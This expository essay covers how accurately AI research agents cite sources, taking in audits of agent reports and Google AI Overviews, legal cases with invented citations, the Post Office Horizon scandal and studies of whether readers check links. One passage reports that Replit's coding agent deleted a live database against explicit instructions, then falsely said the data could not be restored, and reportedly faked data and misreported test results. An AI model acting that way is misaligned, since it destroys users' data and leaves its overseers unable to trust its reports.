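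The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they combine many sources. This is plausible, but the scoring could produce a similar pattern. An agent that reads more pages is likely to write more sentences that combine several of them, and the judge may mark these as unsupported because it tests each page alone. The agent's claims may also be more specific, and so harder to support. An agent limited to two calls might score well because it claims very little.

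Separating these explanations would require repeating the test with a judge that reads all of a sentence's sources together. Until then, a firm shouldn't limit its agent to two searches based on this result. It would be safer to let the agent search and then check each cited sentence against the saved pages.

### Errors when one agent passes notes to another

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. A planner outlines the report, searchers extract or summarise web pages, researchers write notes from that material, and an orchestrator assembles the final text. An August study by Hirsch and colleagues examined three open-source systems of this kind on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench.

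They compared each agent's output with the text that agent had received, instead of with the original web pages. An error in a research agent's note therefore doesn't count against that agent if it was already in the search summary. They distinguished four kinds of error, which the table illustrates with an invented version of the memo in which one agent takes notes and another writes.

| Error | Example |
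|---|---|
| Hallucination | The writer adds that the agency accepts late applications, which no note mentions |
| Reliance on uncited input | The writer takes the closing date from a note that gives no source |
| Uncited output | The note links the date to the agency's page, but the writer drops the link |
| Insufficient citations | The writer combines the agency's date with a figure from the newspaper and links only to the agency |

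All three systems often failed to support their reports with sources. The cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in those from MS-Agent and 7.1% in those from TrajectoryKit. The next table breaks down the results for AI-Q.

| Part of AI-Q | Sampled outputs with an error | Share of final-report errors traced to it |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher, excerpts from one page | 3.8% | None listed |
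| Searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The researcher made the most errors, but the orchestrator caused most of those in the final report. One reason is that the orchestrator doesn't use everything in the notes. The tracing method also makes this result more likely, because it starts at the orchestrator and stops as soon as it finds an error. If the researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method would attribute the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% figure therefore shows where the last error occurred and can leave out earlier ones.

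About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. In one report, a researcher's note correctly cited Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to shareholders, but the orchestrator paraphrased the note without the citation. TrajectoryKit mostly failed by attaching invented statistics to real sources. It ran a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, in every role, while the other two systems used stronger models for the orchestrator. The study can't separate the effect of the model from that of the role.

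A language model made these judgements too. People agreed with its exact verdict on 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

Passing a note from one agent to another resembles a transfer in a chain of custody. A log with the note's hash could show that the orchestrator received exactly what the researcher agent wrote. But the orchestrator then rewrites the note, and the new text stays linked to the source only if the orchestrator includes that link. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited internal note numbers such as "02e74b", which readers cannot trace to a source without the system's record of its notes.

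Accurate transfers also can't correct earlier errors. In one AI-Q run, a search tool's summary contained an invented claim about the US Space Force, and the researcher and orchestrator agents both passed it on accurately. To find such an error, an overseer needs the source snapshot as well as the text that each agent received and produced.

Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. They either gave the orchestrator excerpts from the source pages instead of the researcher's notes, or told it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70%, but the standard errors were three to four points, so this gain could be due to chance. The excerpts also raised the share of citations that supported their sentence from 87.6% to 94.1%. Passing excerpts forward seems sensible anyway, because the source text is then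 rewritten fewer times before it reaches the report.

### Sources that contain AI errors of their own

An agent can cite a source accurately and still repeat an error that an AI system introduced into it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026) estimated that scientific papers from 2025 contain at least 146,932 invented references. The study matched the titles in reference lists against databases of real publications, then compared the share of unmatched titles with the share before language models came into use, so that ordinary typing errors and gaps in the databases wouldn't count. Audits of web links could similarly correct for gaps in the Wayback Machine by running the same test on links from older, human-written reports.

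*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the estimated share of invented references in 2025 ranged from 0.21% on bioRxiv, a biology preprint site, to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts many social science papers. An agent that copies a reference from one of these papers could therefore repeat an invented citation without having made it up itself.

Jeong found a worse problem in AI-written reference answers for the benchmark's questions. Almost all of the papers they cited existed, but about 74% of roughly 360 citations didn't support the claim. Grading agents against these answers would reward them for repeating bad citations. None of these studies measured how many of the web pages that agents cite were AI-written.

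### Why one audit finds 11% and another 53%

Two audits of Google's AI Overviews, the short answers with source links that appear above search results, show why rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 overviews between 13 March and 21 April 2026. A language model split them into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the full text of the pages the overview cited. It found 11.0% of the claims unsupported. The pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%.

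*Does the Citation Matter?* (October 2026) examined 3,474 overviews on medical topics. A different model checked each statement against only the text that statement cited. It judged 52.9% of the 12,175 statements it could score to be unsupported. That rate excludes another 4,996 factual statements that had no citation.

Google's overviews may be less reliable on medical topics, but the two tests would probably disagree even on the same overviews. If the third link in a list supports a sentence that cites only the first, the sentence passes Xu and colleagues' test but fails the other. Amani and colleagues measured this effect in a single study and found that the citation directly after a claim supported it only 30 to 46% of the time. Other citations in the same answer supported more of the claims, and for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14 to 53% of claims had support only in search results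 that the answer didn't cite.

| Audit | What the judge tested | What the judge read | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Single facts | All of the overview's cited pages | 11.0% |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Statements with a citation | The text cited for that statement | 52.9% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Each sentence with each of its links | One page, possibly shortened | 23% to 61%, commercial models |
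| Jeong | Claims with a real reference | Title and abstract | 15.9% or 10.6% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences that need a citation | Saved text of the cited pages | 41% to 93% |

How an audit treats partial support can matter as much as the text. In Jeong's study, GLM-5.1 judged that 46.7% of real citations supported their claims only partly. Counting these as failures would raise the unsupported rate from about 16% to 63%.

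Pages also change between the agent's visit and the audit. When Xu and colleagues collected the cited pages separately, some weather pages had changed, so their audit counted accurate claims about the forecast as unsupported. Their software also skipped YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, although YouTube was the most cited site. Hirsch and colleagues instead used the text saved in the systems' logs, which avoids both changed pages and failed downloads.

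The most useful rate depends on the reader. A client who will click the link beside the closing date needs to know how often that link supports the sentence. An overseer who has the whole log may care more about whether any page the agent read supports it. A firm choosing between two agents should give both the same questions, save the pages they receive, and use the same judge for all the reports. It should also have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts, including some of "supported".

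## Court cases, system failures and studies of readers

Auditors find citation errors because they look for them, but in ordinary use a false citation or a faulty machine record can go unnoticed until it causes a dispute.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for court decisions that would support extending the deadline, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting brief after reading it only for style.

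In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found in *Mata v. Avianca* that six of the decisions the lawyers had relied on did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, looked genuine, with named judges, a docket number and a page reference to the published law reports. But the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided it confirmed that nobody called Varghese had been a party to a case there since electronic filing began in 2010. The docket number and page reference both led to other cases. InterPARES recommends that archivists make the same kind of comparison with an independent register when they have to verify a record.

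Schwartz had searched for the full text of *Varghese* and couldn't find it, but he assumed ChatGPT had access to something he didn't. In March 2023 Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the decisions either. When Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also generated.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and received the reply that the case "does indeed exist". He gave the court undated screenshots of the exchange. His first affidavit strongly suggested that he had asked before submitting the decisions, but he later said that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions. A reliable timestamp would have shown when he asked.

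Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem in March or April, when Avianca and the court first questioned the decisions.

### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the most widely cited list of similar cases. On 23 November, Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the list had reached 2,334 cases. Charlotin finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags information from decisions. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

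Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists cases in which a court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material an AI system had invented. An opponent's allegation isn't enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some unconfirmed cases. The list isn't meant to cover every fake citation.

A false citation therefore gets onto the list only if somebody notices it, a court writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision. Opponents don't always notice errors. In one case, the other side flagged only one quotation in a motion, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in it where lawyers had misquoted an authority, cited it for something it didn't support or taken it from the wrong jurisdiction.

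Access to court documents also affects the count. In June, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) put the total at 1,600, including 1,116 from the United States. Charlotin told Robert that he covers the United States particularly well because court information is more accessible there, so we can't conclude from the American share that American lawyers make more mistakes.

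British counts differ because they measure different things. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 in October by including suspected as well as confirmed cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). That search also covered undisclosed uses of AI unrelated to citations. In one case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim statement that would "achieve the highest sentence". A judge who saw only the finished statement couldn't have known about that instruction.

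Charlotin's quarterly figures fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better models and tools, and doesn't regard invented citations as a major problem. He may be right, but the figures aren't enough to show it, because late reports could still raise the recent totals, and if errors became harder to spot, the count would fall even if filings were no more accurate.

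Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, so the list can't be used to calculate an error rate. Its 2,334 cases could come from a large share of AI-assisted filings or a tiny one. *Mata* shows in detail how invented citations got past two lawyers, but not how often that happens. Measuring the rate would require a sample that includes filings nobody challenged. For scientific papers, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* had a better basis for its estimate because it checked 111 million references, whether or not anyone had complained about them.

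### A real case that didn't support the argument

In January 2026 a lawyer in Delaware filed a brief he had revised with an AI tool. It cited a real 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that people who manage a company on behalf of others usually share its financial interests. The judge, Lori Will (2026), found in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit, contains no such principle. A tool that only checks whether a case exists would have accepted the citation.

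The other side pointed out fabricated quotations and other errors on 27 January. The lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day, but it only removed quotation marks and left the inaccurate descriptions in place. He then insisted that the authorities "are real" and supported his arguments. Both briefs failed because they described *Perconti* inaccurately.

Will's order of 1 July required the lawyer to explain when he used the tool, who entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, who checked the citations and what they used to check them. She also asked whether he had read the decisions before filing the correction. These questions cover much the same information as the production record for the subsidy memo, but the lawyer had to answer them months later in an affidavit.

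Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and didn't verify the authorities himself. Will ordered him to pay $2,500 but excused the firm because it had a policy requiring review of AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

Brinsa also describes a US government lawyer who blamed fabricated quotations on a draft he had filed by mistake, and did not disclose that he had used an AI platform. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. A person's account of how an agent was used can therefore mislead an overseer as badly as the agent's own account.

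### The Horizon accounts

The British Post Office case shows how much damage a trusted machine record can do, although it involved no language models. From the late 1990s, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon used recorded transactions to calculate how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If the sub-postmaster who ran the branch counted less, the difference appeared as a shortfall.

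Prosecutors treated these shortfalls as evidence of theft. Some sub-postmasters couldn't explain a shortfall but signed off the accounts to keep trading, which exposed them to charges of false accounting. According to the Law Gazette, more than 900 people were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015.

A software fault could also produce a shortfall. In 2015 a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, she pressed the key repeatedly, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The branch appeared £24,000 short, and a hash chain over those entries would not have detected the error.

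The decisive evidence came from a civil case that 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, brought against the Post Office. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Much of the evidence came from Fujitsu's own fault reports and its "Known Error Log", in which engineers described problems and how to deal with them. The Post Office had resisted disclosing that log.

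The engineers kept these records to support the system, not to defend anyone in court, so the records were more revealing than the accounts. But a defendant who didn't know about them couldn't use them. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had asked for more of Horizon's data and blamed the system at her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021. Parliament later quashed hundreds more through an Act that became law on 24 May 2024 (Mayer Brown, 2025).

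### The presumption that computers work properly

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer-produced statement inadmissible in England and Wales unless the party offering it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the statement. Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's advice. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the common-law presumption that replaced it:

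1. The court assumes that the computer was working correctly.
2. The defendant can challenge this by showing that the software may not have been.
3. The prosecution must then prove that it was.

The second step was the obstacle for sub-postmasters. They could see that their cash didn't match Horizon's figure, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that contained evidence of software faults. A client who disputes an agent's log would be in a similar position if only the firm that ran the agent had a list of the harness's known bugs.

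The Ministry of Justice disputes that the presumption caused the injustice. In a statement quoted by BCS, the British professional body for computing, it blamed "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". Those failures were central, and no rule of evidence can guarantee honest disclosure. But the presumption also meant that the Post Office didn't have to examine Horizon's faults before relying on its figures. Hamilton, a former sub-postmaster whose conviction was overturned, told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove the computer was working.

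Bringing back section 69 might achieve less than its supporters hope. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords held that a witness who knew how a computer was used could satisfy the section without being a computer expert. The witness was a store detective who testified about a shop's till records. A Post Office manager could perhaps have vouched for Horizon in much the same way. Requiring the prosecution to disclose known faults would have addressed the problem more directly.

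The government's call for evidence on the presumption ran from January to April 2025. In the House of Lords, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* that would have reinstated section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that, in the Lords debate on 10 March 2026, Lord Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. Lord Beamish thought the government had put its own review in the "too hard to deal with" category. In the same record, Baroness Kidron called the planned change a "quick fix" and asked for a fuller review of the presumption.

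The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer. The item's stated aim was to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, a much narrower aim than abolishing the presumption. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that another minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

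Any new rule would also need a workable way to classify the records agents produce. The government's 2025 proposal would cover evidence that software, including AI, generates, but exclude material that a device only captures or records, such as emails and photographs. The closing date in the memo would presumably be generated evidence, and the email recorded evidence. The harness's log is harder to classify because it records events, but software determines which events are recorded and how they are described, as it did for Horizon's transaction entries.

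### An agent that said the data was gone

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to make further changes without permission. According to his posts, it still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then told him it couldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked.

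Restoring the database showed that the agent's statement was false. A transcript of the conversation would only have repeated the statement. The agent may have been wrong about what the rollback function could do, so the case doesn't show that it tried to deceive anyone.

Lemkin also complained that the agent had covered up bugs with made-up data and misreported test results. When he asked it to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had "panicked", which news reports repeated as a confession. The agent's own account is not evidence of what caused the deletion.

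Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced a separation between development and live databases. Most of the other public details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. They are good evidence that an agent can misreport the effects of its own actions, but one customer's experience doesn't show how often Replit's agent did so.

### Do readers open the sources?

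People rarely click the links in AI answers. *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (Pew Research Center, 2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. When a search page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

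These figures measure checking only indirectly, because readers can check an answer through an ordinary result, and those who click a source may only want to read more. Pew also didn't control which searches showed summaries, so differences in the kinds of question people asked could explain part of the gap between 8% and 15%. Still, so few readers clicked that most can't have compared the summaries with the cited pages.

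*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers significantly more when the answers included citations, even random ones. Participants asked the chatbot questions and saw answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but participants chose whether to check, so some may have checked because they already doubted the answer.

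Sources can also help people reject wrong answers. In a preregistered experiment with 308 participants, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) varied whether a model's answers came with explanations and sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but they relied less on incorrect answers when sources were available. This is compatible with the finding about random citations, because Ding and colleagues asked people how much they trusted an answer, while Kim and colleagues measured whether people went along with wrong ones.

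An interface that displays the supporting passage saves the reader a click, but the benefit depends on who wrote and selected the text. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge factual claims using retrieved passages, a model's explanation, or both. People were about equally accurate with passages alone and explanations alone, and faster with explanations. But they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong, and having both was no better than having the passages alone.

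Highlighting has a similar weakness. In *HoT* (2025), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues had models mark the key facts in a question and the parts of the answer that used them. Under time pressure, people recognised correct answers faster and more accurately with the highlights, but the highlights also made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

Neither experiment tested long research reports with a citation beside each claim, so the size of the effect on an overseer's work is unknown. For the subsidy memo, the results support quoting the agency with enough surrounding text to show any conditions on the closing date.
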